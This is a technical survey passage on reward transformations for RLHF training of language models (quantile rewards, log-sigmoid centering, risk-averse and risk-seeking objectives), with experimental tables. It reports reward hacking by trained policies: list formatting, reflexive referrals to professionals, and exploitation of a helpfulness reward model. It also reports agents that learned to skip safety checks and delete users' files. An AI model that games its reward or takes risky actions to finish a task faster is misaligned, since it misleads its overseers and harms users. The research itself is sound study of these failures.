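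One can compare the trained policy with the base policy after applying the same selection procedure to both. For any such procedure, some transformed reward provably makes the ordinary KL-regularized objective yield the best policy. For best-of-n and worst-of-n with continuous scores, the transformation is a function of the quantile that depends only on n and β. Researchers can therefore search for it numerically, without training a language model.

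In these calculations, exp(10u) came close to the optimum for best-of-4, and −exp(−10u) came close for worst-of-4. Neither the identity nor the logarithm was best for best-of-4. The function exp(10u) has 63% of its range in the top tenth of responses, and −exp(−10u) has 63% in the bottom tenth. Using exp(10u) also puts more weight where estimates are coarsest. The top 1% of responses, which are hard to tell apart with 100 samples, account for almost 10% of its range but only 1% of the identity's.

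Balashankar and colleagues then trained models based on Google's PaLM 2, using PPO with the transformed quantile rewards. The largest improvements over the best competing method were:

| Task | Selection after training | Increase in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Best-of-4 | up to 3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Best-of-4 | up to 8% |
| Harmless dialogue | Worst-of-4 | up to 5% |

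The competing methods were IPO, BoNBoN, BOND and PPO with the original scores. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses, and it agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs. The gains are the largest observed over a range of KL divergences, so typical gains may be smaller. But the functions chosen by calculation worked in training as predicted, with exp(5u) doing better for best-of-2 and exp(10u) for best-of-4. Both beat the competing methods at n = 2, 4 and 32.

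Without any later selection, the plain quantile reward achieved higher win rates than the competing methods on both dialogue tasks and similar win rates on summaries. It performed about as well as GRPO, and Balashankar and colleagues also report less reward hacking.

They describe ordinary reward models as miscalibrated because, for ten sample prompts, scores didn't rise linearly with quantiles. Bradley–Terry scores are meant to predict odds rather than percentiles, so this isn't a defect in them. It is more useful to know that the relationship differed between prompts, so a developer could not convert all scores to quantiles with a single function.

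### An exact normalizer

The uniform distribution of quantile rewards also solves a computational problem. Rearranging the exponential-tilting solution gives

β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

If Z were known, a developer could train the policy by regression, fitting the left side to the right side one response at a time. But Z is an average over all possible responses, and rare high scores can dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. DPO avoids estimating Z by using pairs of responses, for which Z cancels.

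With continuous quantile rewards, Z is the same for every prompt:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) therefore minimizes the average of

(q(x, y) − β log Z − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)])².

Training initially raises the probability of responses whose quantile is above β log Z and lowers the rest. For β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.77, so the top 23% of responses gain probability. For β = 0.01, only the top 5% do. The normalizer Z can also be calculated for other functions of the quantile. For log u, Z is β/(β + 1), which equals 1/n when β = 1/(n − 1), as in the derivation of best-of-n.

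The method can work with few reference responses. With a single reference, the estimated quantile q̂ is either 0 or 1, but its average over possible references is the true quantile q. Squared-error regression fits averages, so the noise can average out across many similar prompts. The errors don't average out this way for the logarithm, because the average of log q̂ differs from log q and log 0 is infinite. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that the logarithm performed slightly worse than the quantile itself.

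The experiments compared QRPO with three methods that use pairs of responses. DPO and SimPO use only which response scores higher, though SimPO also adjusts for response length. REBEL fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference in scores. Each method had a tuning budget of 225 training runs. The first four rows show win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and the last shows the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

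| Model and data | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 32.7% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every row. Matrenok and colleagues attribute this to its use of absolute rewards instead of comparisons between two training responses. But the quantile transformation discards the score's absolute size and keeps only the response's position relative to the base policy. REBEL, the one method that used score differences directly, did worse than QRPO throughout. This suggests that the useful extra information is where a response stands among typical ones, though REBEL also differs from QRPO in that it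 trains on pairs.

The evidence on response length is mixed. On Magpie-Air, QRPO and REBEL were less biased toward longer answers than DPO and SimPO. The reward model had been explicitly trained to avoid this bias, and turning its scores into pairwise labels may have lost some of the benefit. But on UltraFeedback, the win rate of QRPO's Llama model fell from 65.6% to 49.8% after correcting for length, so length probably still helped it considerably.

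Using more reference responses improved results when the base policy had written the training responses. It helped little when a stronger model had written them, because most of its responses outscored nearly all the references. The same limit applies once the trained policy is much better than the base policy, since almost all its responses have quantiles close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds and measuring quantiles against the latest policy each time. This restores the distinctions among good responses but makes the reward depend on a changing policy again, as in GOPO, though the policy used for comparison stays fixed within each round.

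## The log-sigmoid transformation of centered rewards

Quantile rewards discard the gaps between a reward model's scores. A less drastic option keeps the scores but compresses them above a chosen level, so that an already good response gains little from scoring even higher. Wang and colleagues derive such a curve, the log-sigmoid transformation, from an explicit goal for training. If r_ref(x) is the score of a reference response to prompt x, the transformed reward is

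u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The difference inside the logistic function is the centered reward.

### Conditioning on a good response

The derivation begins with a yes-or-no variable G, which equals 1 if a response is good. The goal is a policy that answers as the base policy would if one kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

π(y | x, G = 1) = π₀(y | x) P(G = 1 | x, y)/P(G = 1 | x).

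The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt. To make the strength of the change adjustable, Wang and colleagues raise the probability of being good to the power 1/β, so the target becomes proportional to

π₀(y | x) P(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β).

If 1/β is a whole number k, this is the base policy restricted to responses that pass k independent verdicts in a row.

The optimum of the KL-regularized objective with reward u is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(u(x, y)/β). The two distributions coincide if

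u(x, y) = log P(G = 1 | x, y).

Wang and colleagues count a response as "good" if an annotator would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this preference is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)). The transformed reward is the logarithm of this probability.

At β = 1, the optimal policy is what one would get by drawing responses from the base policy, comparing each with the reference once and keeping the winners. For the four responses and a reference score of 2, the results are:

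| Response | Base policy | Optimum, D at 6 | Optimum, D at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| B | 30% | 24.7% | 26.8% |
| C | 20% | 30.6% | 33.2% |
| D | 10% | 30.1% | 24.3% |

With the original scores, D gets 94% if it scores 6 and 43% if it scores 3. The transformed scores give different results partly because the transformation shrinks all the gaps, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the base policy. Halving β for the transformed scores corrects for most of this effect. D then gets 41% with a score of 3, about the same as with the original scores, but only 55% with a score of 6.

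### Why centering comes first

Applying log σ to uncentered Bradley–Terry scores would be a mistake, because the result would depend on each prompt's arbitrary offset, which centering removes. Suppose the reward model adds 10 to all four scores. Every response then gets a reward within 0.00005 of zero, and the optimum is almost exactly the base policy, with D at 10%. If the reward model subtracts 10 instead, log σ is nearly linear over the whole range of scores, and D gets 94% (with its score 4 points above C's).

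A reward model doesn't need a reference if annotators label single responses as good or bad and the model learns the log-odds of "good". In that case, log σ of the score is already the log probability that the response is labeled good.

Centered rewards still depend on the scale of the scores. When D scores 6, doubling all the scores raises D's probability from 30% to 41%, whereas halving β raises it to 55%. These changes would be equivalent without the transformation, but because they now differ, a developer can't fully correct for a change of units by retuning β. The log-sigmoid transformation is still a cardinal method, and it relies on Bradley–Terry scores having the right scale to predict win probabilities.

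### Gains near certainty

The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), the predicted chance that the response loses to the reference. A small increase in z therefore raises the transformed reward by almost the same amount if the response nearly always loses, by half as much if it matches the reference, and by almost nothing if it nearly always wins.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their scores differ by 2.3, so at β = 1, optimizing the original scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. After the transformation, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would see little difference between the two responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish them.

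The contrast holds at realistic values of β. In their helpfulness experiments, Wang and colleagues used coefficients from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the original scores and from about 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed ones, because the transformed reward needs a weaker penalty to reach the same KL divergence. At the lowest value in each range, the factor is about 250 billion for the original scores and 1.6 for the transformed ones. The factor is 1.6 because a β of about 0.02 amounts to requiring 49 wins in a row, which the first response achieves 61% of the time and the second 95%.

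The transformed reward cannot exceed zero, but most of the protection comes from how flat the curve is near that ceiling. The ceiling alone offers little. A response that matches the reference has a reward of −log 2, so a better one can gain at most a factor of 2^(1/β) over it, which is 2 at β = 1 and several hundred trillion at the lowest coefficient.

When two responses score well below the reference, the transformation preserves nearly the full gap between their rewards, along with any error in that gap. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in preserving these gaps, because training then concentrates on prompts that the policy still answers badly.

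### Choosing the reference

The reference determines where the curve flattens. At β = 1, D's probability in the example varies as follows.

| Reference score | D at 6 | D at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 30.1% | 24.3% |
| 6 | 88.3% | 41.8% |
| No transformation | 93.7% | 42.7% |

A low reference leaves training little to improve, because most responses already count as good. The transformation has almost no effect when the reference is high, because all the scores then lie on the nearly straight part of the curve. Wang and colleagues recommend a level that represents a good response, is within the policy's reach, and lies where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful.

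A refusal meets that standard for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they use the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores for the prompt, which is C's score of 2 in the example.

To estimate the percentile, they sample 64 responses to each prompt and train two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt alone. They then assume that scores are normally distributed, which puts the 85th percentile 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. This avoids sampling responses to new prompts but lets extreme scores affect the reference. In the example, the formula gives 2.0 if D scores 3 and 3.1 if D scores 6, although the true percentile is 2 in both cases. Raising D's score from 3 to 6 therefore raises its probability from 25% to 49%, whereas with the true percentile it would rise from 24% to 30%. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only four responses.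 Taking the percentile directly from the sampled scores would avoid the problem.

### Adding rewards as a logical AND

Developers often want responses to be good in several ways at once, such as helpful and harmless. They usually add the scores of separate reward models, perhaps with weights, so a very high score on one property can make up for a poor score on another.

Wang and colleagues instead aim for the base policy conditioned on a response being good in every respect. By the earlier argument, the right reward is the logarithm of the probability that all the verdicts are favorable. If the verdicts are independent for a given prompt and response, that probability is the product of the separate ones, and its logarithm is the sum

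log σ(r₁(x, y) − r₁,ref(x)) + log σ(r₂(x, y) − r₂,ref(x)) + …

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 2.20 for the first response, and −0.20 and 4.60 for the second. Both pairs sum to 4.39, so the two responses get the same total score before the transformation. The chances of beating the reference on both properties are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45, so at β = 1 the transformed rewards favor the balanced response by 1.8 to 1.

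In best-of-n sampling, transforming two reward models' scores before adding them can also change which candidate ranks first, although transforming a single model's scores never does.

The independence assumption only requires the verdicts on different properties to be independent given the prompt and response, so helpful responses may still tend to be more harmful. This can fail, for example if an annotator who dislikes a response marks it down on everything. Dependence hardly matters in the example, because the balanced response is good on both counts with a probability between 0.80 and 0.90 regardless, and the other with a probability between 0.44 and 0.45, so the ratio stays between about 1.8 and 2.0. The assumption matters much more with many properties. Ten verdicts that are each 90% likely to be favorable are all favorable 35% of the time if independent, but anywhere from 0% to 90%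 of the time otherwise. And if two reward models measure the same quality, the sum counts it twice.

The sum has no explicit weights, so the reference values set how much each property counts. Lowering the reference for one property makes its reward flatten sooner, which shifts the emphasis to the others.

### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on Anthropic's public collections of helpfulness comparisons (44,000 dialogues) and harmlessness comparisons (42,000 dialogues). They used half of each collection to train a 220-million-parameter reward model based on T5, an older Google language model, and the other half as a source of prompts for PPO. The policy was the smallest version of PaLM 2, fine-tuned beforehand on the preferred helpful responses. For each reward, they trained policies for 20,000 steps at several values of β and compared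 them at equal KL divergence.

They used two judges. The first was a much larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. With this judge, a response won if it scored above the 85th percentile of the base policy's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The second was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model that compared each response with a random one from the base policy. It judged each pair eight times in each order, and the majority verdict determined the winner.

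At every level of KL divergence, the win rate was higher with the transformed reward, for both properties and under both judges. The agreement between judges matters because the first judge has two weaknesses that the PaLM 2 judge does not. It learned from the same annotators as the reward model under test, so it may share some of that model's biases, and its criterion for helpfulness closely resembles the goal built into the transformed reward.

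Wang and colleagues compared pairs of policies matched at a KL divergence of about 18 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness. As the theory predicts, the policies trained on transformed rewards produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores.

They also counted two shortcuts that raise the score without necessarily improving the answer: formatting helpful answers as lists, and telling users to consult a professional such as a therapist or lawyer. Both were much less common with the transformed reward. The evidence from lists is stronger, because Eisenstein and colleagues had already identified that shortcut. Wang and colleagues found the other by looking for recurring themes in responses from a policy trained on the original scores, so they could have missed shortcuts that appear only with the transformed reward.

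Separate tests on helpfulness show that the method needs both of its parts. Centering alone made no difference, as expected, because it does not change the optimum. Applying log σ without centering gave worse results than using the original scores.

#### Results with both properties

Wang and colleagues compared two ways to combine the properties: summing the transformed rewards and taking weighted sums of the original scores. They tried nine weights and reported the best, but chose the references for their own method mostly by reasoning, so the weighted sums received more tuning. However, they counted a response as a win only if the larger T5 model scored it above the base policy's median on both properties. This criterion is a logical AND, which favors their method because it was designed to achieve one.

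The transformed sum did better than the weighted sum both in PPO and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 candidates. Best-of-n sampling involves no training, so easier optimization can't explain the advantage there. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage in best-of-n sampling, and in PPO at low KL divergence, mainly to the AND effect, since a policy close to the base policy has little opportunity for reward hacking. At high KL divergence, the weighted sum's win rate fell and the difference became much larger.

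With the weighted sum, responses often scored very high on one property and much lower on the other. Wang and colleagues found that the policy pushed harmlessness scores to extremes even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness reward model more heavily to keep the helpfulness score up. Summing the transformed rewards produced more balanced scores.

### The centered sigmoid reward

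Omitting the logarithm gives a different curve. The centered sigmoid reward is

σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

the predicted probability that a response beats the reference. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose it as "Preference as Reward" and later tested it against the log-sigmoid transformation. They average it over several reference responses from the base policy, ten per prompt by default. With many references, it approaches the average preference probability that identity preference optimization (IPO) maximizes.

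The centered sigmoid reward lies between 0 and 1, while the log-sigmoid reward has no lower limit. Their slopes show what this means for training:

| Centered reward | Slope of log-sigmoid | Slope of centered sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The log-sigmoid and centered sigmoid rewards behave almost identically for very good responses but differ sharply for bad ones. The log-sigmoid reward keeps falling as a response gets worse, while the centered sigmoid reward is almost the same for a bad response as for a terrible one.

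Fu and colleagues base this shape on two design principles. Rewards should be bounded, because large ones make PPO's value function hard to train. They should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because low-reward regions are safer to optimize than high-reward ones. Since training starts from the policy that supplies the references, centered rewards are initially near zero, where the curve is steepest. The curve therefore follows the second principle better for typical responses early in training than for the worst responses, where it is as flat as it is at the top.

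### Other definitions of a good response

The log-sigmoid derivation is valid, but its result depends on how "good" is defined. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* uses the same Bayesian argument but defines a response as good with probability exp(r), where the score r never exceeds zero, so the logarithm of that probability is the original score. The paper also considers a yes-or-no rule, such as a ban on curse words, under which acceptable responses keep their relative probabilities and all others get zero.

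The table applies five definitions to the example at β = 1, with C as the reference.

| Probability that a response is good | D at 6 | D at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(score minus the highest score) | 93.7% | 42.7% |
| Chance that an annotator prefers it to the reference | 30.1% | 24.3% |
| 1 if it scores at least as high as the reference, otherwise 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chance that an annotator prefers it to a random base-policy response | 18.9% | 16.8% |
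| Chance that it outscores a random base-policy response (ties count half) | 19.0% | 19.0% |

The third and fifth definitions are ordinal. The fifth is the quantile reward interpreted as a probability, and its logarithm is the reward that leads to best-of-n when scores are continuous.

A reasonable objection to the first definition is that C's chance of being good depends on D's score. It is 37% if D scores 3 but only 2% if D scores 6. A win against a fixed reference is a more natural notion of quality, and annotators can check it. But they can also check wins against random responses, so this argument doesn't favor the log-sigmoid transformation in particular.

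Preference data cannot determine the choice either. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, study which measures of a policy's quality follow from such data alone. They require the measure to be an increasing function h of the win probability P for a single prompt, response and opponent, and to average the results for mixtures of these in proportion to how often each occurs. They prove that the only such measures are averages of h(P), and that any strictly increasing h qualifies. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting h to the log-odds gives the average score, up to a constant. With the reference as the only opponent, h(P) = log P gives the log-sigmoid reward and h(P) = P gives the centered sigmoid reward.

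The developer therefore has to choose h on other grounds. A curve that flattens above a reference suits harmlessness, where a response can be harmless enough. It suits a hard research question less well if the developer wants the best answer available and the reward model can rank that answer above the others.

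## Risk attitudes of concave and convex transformations

Applying a curve to scores before averaging them changes how training treats risk. A concave curve, which flattens as scores rise, helps a steady policy relative to one that is sometimes excellent and sometimes poor, while a convex curve, which steepens, helps the erratic policy.

### A sure score and a gamble

A function u is concave if its slope falls as the score rises, and convex if its slope rises. Let m be a policy's average score. A concave function never rises above its tangent at m, so u(r) ≤ u(m) + u′(m)(r − m) for every score r. Averaging both sides removes the last term, because r − m averages zero. What remains is Jensen's inequality:

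E[u(r)] ≤ u(E[r]).

A learner that maximizes the average of a concave u therefore favors a guaranteed score over a gamble with the same mean, which makes it risk-averse. For a convex u, the inequality reverses and the learner is risk-seeking.

One policy always scores 2, and another scores 0 or 4.2 equally often. The last column of the table gives the second policy's certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed score that the learner values as much as the gamble.

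| Transformation | Sure score of 2 | Gamble on 0 or 4.2 | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Exponential | 7.39 | 33.84 | 3.52 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference 2 | −0.69 | −1.12 | 1.28 |
| Centered sigmoid, reference 2 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 2.04 |

The gamble has the higher average under the raw scores and the exponential, but the sure score has the higher value under the log-sigmoid. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, call the difference between the mean and the certainty equivalent the risk premium. Here it is 0.82 for the log-sigmoid and −1.42 for the exponential. Under the log-sigmoid, no improvement in the better outcome would make the gamble preferable, because log-sigmoid values never exceed zero. Even an infinite score half the time would raise the average only to −1.06, which is still below the value of the sure score.

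The centered sigmoid gives the gamble a slightly higher expected transformed reward, but only because the gamble has the higher mean score. The curve is convex below the reference and concave above it, so its risk attitude depends on where the scores lie. An even gamble on −2 or 2 has an expected transformed reward of 0.26, compared with 0.12 for a sure 0, while a sure 4 gives 0.88, compared with 0.74 for an even gamble on 2 or 6. On prompts that the policy answers badly, this reward therefore encourages risk-taking.

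In 1964, the economist John Pratt proposed −u″/u′ as a measure of risk aversion at a given point. For small gambles, the risk premium is about half this measure times the variance. For the log-sigmoid, the measure equals σ(r − r_ref), the predicted chance that the response beats the reference, so it is close to 1 for very good responses and close to 0 for very bad ones. This may surprise a developer who chose the log-sigmoid for safety. The function penalizes bad responses heavily, but it is nearly risk-neutral for gambles between two bad ones. If the reference is 6 instead of 2, the gamble in the table becomes preferable under the log-sigmoid.

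### Where the chance comes from

#### The policy's own sampling

A language model that samples its responses produces a lottery over scores, but it also sets the probabilities. If each response has a fixed score, then with unlimited optimization and no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. An increasing u leaves that response on top whether u is concave or convex. For example, if the two available responses score 4.2 and 0, even the most risk-averse learner should always give the one that scores 4.2.

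*The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that, with regularization, two rewards that rank responses in the same order can have different optimal policies. For fixed scores, the risk attitude therefore matters only when something, such as a KL penalty or early stopping, keeps the policy from concentrating on the top response. In that case, a concave transformation favors policies that reliably give decent responses over policies with a higher average score but more failures.

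#### Noisy raters

A transformation can change which response is best if the same response gets different scores at different times, as with the language-model grader, which might give a text a 2 and later a 10. Suppose one response always scores 2 and another randomly scores 0 or 4.2. The policy can't control which score the second response gets, so it faces the gamble in the table.

Applying a concave function to each grade and then averaging penalizes responses that graders disagree about. Averaging many grades before applying the function removes most of this penalty. A Bradley–Terry reward model has in a sense already averaged, since it returns one number however much the annotators disagreed, so applying a log-sigmoid to that number adds no penalty for disagreement.

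#### Uncertain consequences

Chance has more serious consequences when an agent acts through software tools. If a user asks it to free disk space, it can delete files immediately, which usually works but occasionally destroys something the user needs. Checking first takes a little extra time on every task but reduces the risk of that loss.

Dong, Shi and colleagues built 1,295 tasks of this kind, with a hidden hazard in about 12% of episodes, and trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their method gives each response in a group of G a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(−2zᵢ), where zᵢ is its ordinary GRPO advantage. It then replaces that advantage with 1 − Gwᵢ, so the worst outcomes dominate the update. The table shows how often hazardous episodes ended in harm.

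| Method | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalties eight times as large | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |
| TAP on raw scores | 71.9% | 90.8% | 99.6% |

Under GRPO, the models learned to skip the check because acting directly had the higher average reward. Larger penalties helped little because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels most of the increase. TAP reduced harm, and the agents still completed 94% to 99% of tasks in episodes without a hazard. But harm remained common in hazardous episodes, and for OLMo-3-7B the improvement over the untrained model was small.

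The last row shows that the scale of the scores matters. With raw scores and a fixed exponent, the difference in weight between good and bad responses depends on the spread of the group's scores. As training makes the responses more alike, the weights become nearly equal and the method turns into ordinary mean-reward training. Standardizing the scores prevents this, but it makes the aversion to a loss of a given size depend on how much the other responses in the group vary. This dependence is hard to attribute to the user whose preferences the method is meant to represent.

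In tasks with several steps, both the agent's choice of action and the environment's response can be random. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, compute a separate certainty equivalent for each. When a model only writes text, the environment adds no randomness during writing, because choosing a token always appends that token to the text.

### Transforming a prompt's average

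The prompt is also random. A policy may score 2 on every prompt, or 0 on half of them and 4.2 on the rest. A concave function of the scores can favor the first policy here too, but this preference is about fairness between prompts, and it makes sense only if scores are comparable across prompts.

A developer can express such a preference without being risk-averse within a prompt by averaging each prompt's scores first and then transforming the average. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO and rejection sampling implicitly maximize objectives of this form, where the average is the prompt's success rate.

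Any increasing function applied to the average scores in the example gives the gamble the higher value, because 2.1 is more than 2. The function's shape matters only for trade-offs between prompts. The logarithm ranks success rates of 50% on each of two prompts higher than rates of 10% and 95%, although the second pair has the higher mean. GRPO's arcsine objective is concave below a success rate of 50% and convex above it, so it ranks 20% on both prompts higher than 0% and 40%, but ranks 80% on both lower than 60% and 100%.

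Transforming individual right-or-wrong rewards, by contrast, only changes their units. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond fixed functions of the success rate by basing each prompt's weight on where its success rate ranks among all prompts and how many others have similar rates.

### The optimal value of the KL-regularized objective

A convex function also appears in ordinary expected-reward training, even when nobody transforms the scores. The KL-regularized objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the policy's divergence from the tilted distribution, so the highest value it can reach for a prompt is

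β log Z(x) = β log E_π₀[exp(r/β)],

where the average runs over the base policy's responses. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use the same result, in the form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, to train agents with adjustable attitudes to risk.

The optimal value is also the certainty equivalent of one response from the base policy, for a learner whose utility is exp(r/β). Since the exponential is convex, this learner is risk-seeking, and more so at lower β. For the four responses A to D, the values are:

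| β | D at 6 | D at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (average score) | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 3.76 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 5.77 | 2.77 |
| Near zero (highest score) | 6.00 | 3.00 |

At large β, the value is close to the mean reward plus the variance divided by 2β. Spread in the rewards raises the value because the optimizer can shift probability toward the better responses. At β = 1, a developer choosing a base policy should assign a value of 3.52 to one that scores 0 or 4.2 equally often and a value of 2 to one that always scores 2.

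The risk-seeking valuation applies to the base policy's responses, which are the starting point for optimization. The objective remains neutral about the spread of the optimized policy's own scores, so two policies with the same average score and the same divergence are equally good.

#### Uncertain scores

The exponential formula has a different effect if the scores themselves are uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of a response as a random quantity, estimated for example by several reward models. They derive two single numbers that could replace it:

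β log E[exp(r/β)] and −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

The averages are now taken over the possible scores of one response. The first, optimistic value is at least as high as the mean, so uncertainty raises a response's value. The second, pessimistic value is at most the mean. If two reward models give a response 0 and 4.2 and β = 1, the optimistic value is 3.52 and the pessimistic value is 0.68. Hahami and colleagues recommend pessimism against reward hacking. For normally distributed scores, the pessimistic value is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions, this formula can be too low. In the example it gives about −0.1, which is lower than either model's score.

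Ordinary policy gradients are risk-neutral. They average noisy scores before any exponential is applied, so in expectation they use the mean of 2.1. If statistical accept–reject sampling draws a fresh noisy score for each candidate, it accepts a response in proportion to the average of exp(r/β), which favors responses with more variable scores. The two methods have the same target only when scores are fixed.

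For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the pessimism coefficient equal to the KL coefficient. The two can be set separately, since the KL coefficient controls how far the policy may move from the base policy and the pessimism coefficient how much an uncertain score is discounted.

### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a consumer for whom the first piece of bread is immensely valuable and each further piece is worth less. The Inada transformation applies a similar idea to scores. Below a threshold τ, it multiplies the shortfall r − τ by a penalty factor. Above τ, it returns

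[(r − τ + 1)^(1 − γ) − 1]/(1 − γ),

or log(r − τ + 1) if γ = 1. Higher values of γ make the curve flatten sooner.

A search on validation data selected a penalty factor of 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. A score of −3 becomes −6, while a score of 3 becomes 1.39. The curve is concave throughout and assigns 1.10 to the sure score of 2 and 0.82 to the gamble. It doesn't strictly satisfy the Inada conditions, which require the slope to grow without limit at the bottom, because its slope never exceeds 2.

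Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model compared its responses with those of a policy trained on the sum of the untransformed scores. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the transformation won 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of the total and lost about 11%.

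The two halves of the curve had very different effects:

| Transformation of harmlessness | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper below, flatter above | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Only flatter above | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Only steeper below | 65% | 52% | 60% |

When only the upper half of the curve was changed, the model gave evasive answers so often that it almost never won helpfulness comparisons. The steeper penalty for low scores seems to be the more useful part of the transformation.

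Doubling the slope below zero also gives harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned the transformation but compared it only with an equally weighted sum, so better weights might have achieved some of the same improvement. The fixed threshold is also a weakness because per-prompt offsets can make the extra penalty apply to acceptable responses on one prompt and miss harmful ones on another.

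### Risk-seeking GRPO

Mathematics offers a good reason to seek risk. If a program can check the answers, one correct solution among many attempts may be all a user needs. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward for each prompt with

(1/η) log E_π[exp(ηr)],

where η > 0 sets the appetite for risk. As η grows, the objective moves from the mean reward toward the maximum. It has the same form as the optimal value above, with η in place of 1/β, but the average now runs over the responses of the policy in training. In a group of responses, the advantage is

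Aᵢ = (1/η)[exp(ηrᵢ)/M − 1],

where M is the group's average of exp(ηr). For one sample each of A, B, C and D with η = 1, the advantages are −0.87, −0.65, −0.05 and 1.58 if D scores 3, and −0.99, −0.97, −0.93 and 2.89 if D scores 6. Per-prompt offsets cancel, but the sizes of the gaps matter, and so does their scale.

#### The bandit experiment

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on a bandit with 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action had a reward of 1.0, and a separate peak had a reward of 0.6. Training started from a policy concentrated on the lower peak, much as a pretrained model favors familiar solutions. Ordinary policy gradients settled at 0.6, and so did the method with η below 4. With η at 4 or more, the policy reached 1.0.

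The rewards were fixed, so the best action was the same for every η. The transformation changed only the path of training. An ordinary update can lower the probability of the best action when another action is above average and much more common. Jiang and colleagues prove that this can't happen if η is at least

(1/Δ) log(1/p*),

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards and p* is the current probability of the best action. At that level, every other action has a negative advantage. Starting from the base policy in the running example, η = 2.3 is enough if D scores 3, and about 0.6 is enough if D scores 6. Beyond some point, though, raising η further slows progress, because the factor 1/η shrinks every update.

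#### Mathematics results

The main experiments used right-or-wrong rewards and η = 2. The table gives average success rates over six benchmarks, for one attempt and for 32 attempts per problem.

| Model and training data | GRPO, 1 attempt | Risk-seeking, 1 attempt | GRPO, 32 attempts | Risk-seeking, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
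| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5% | 26.4% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7% | 24.8% | 41.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

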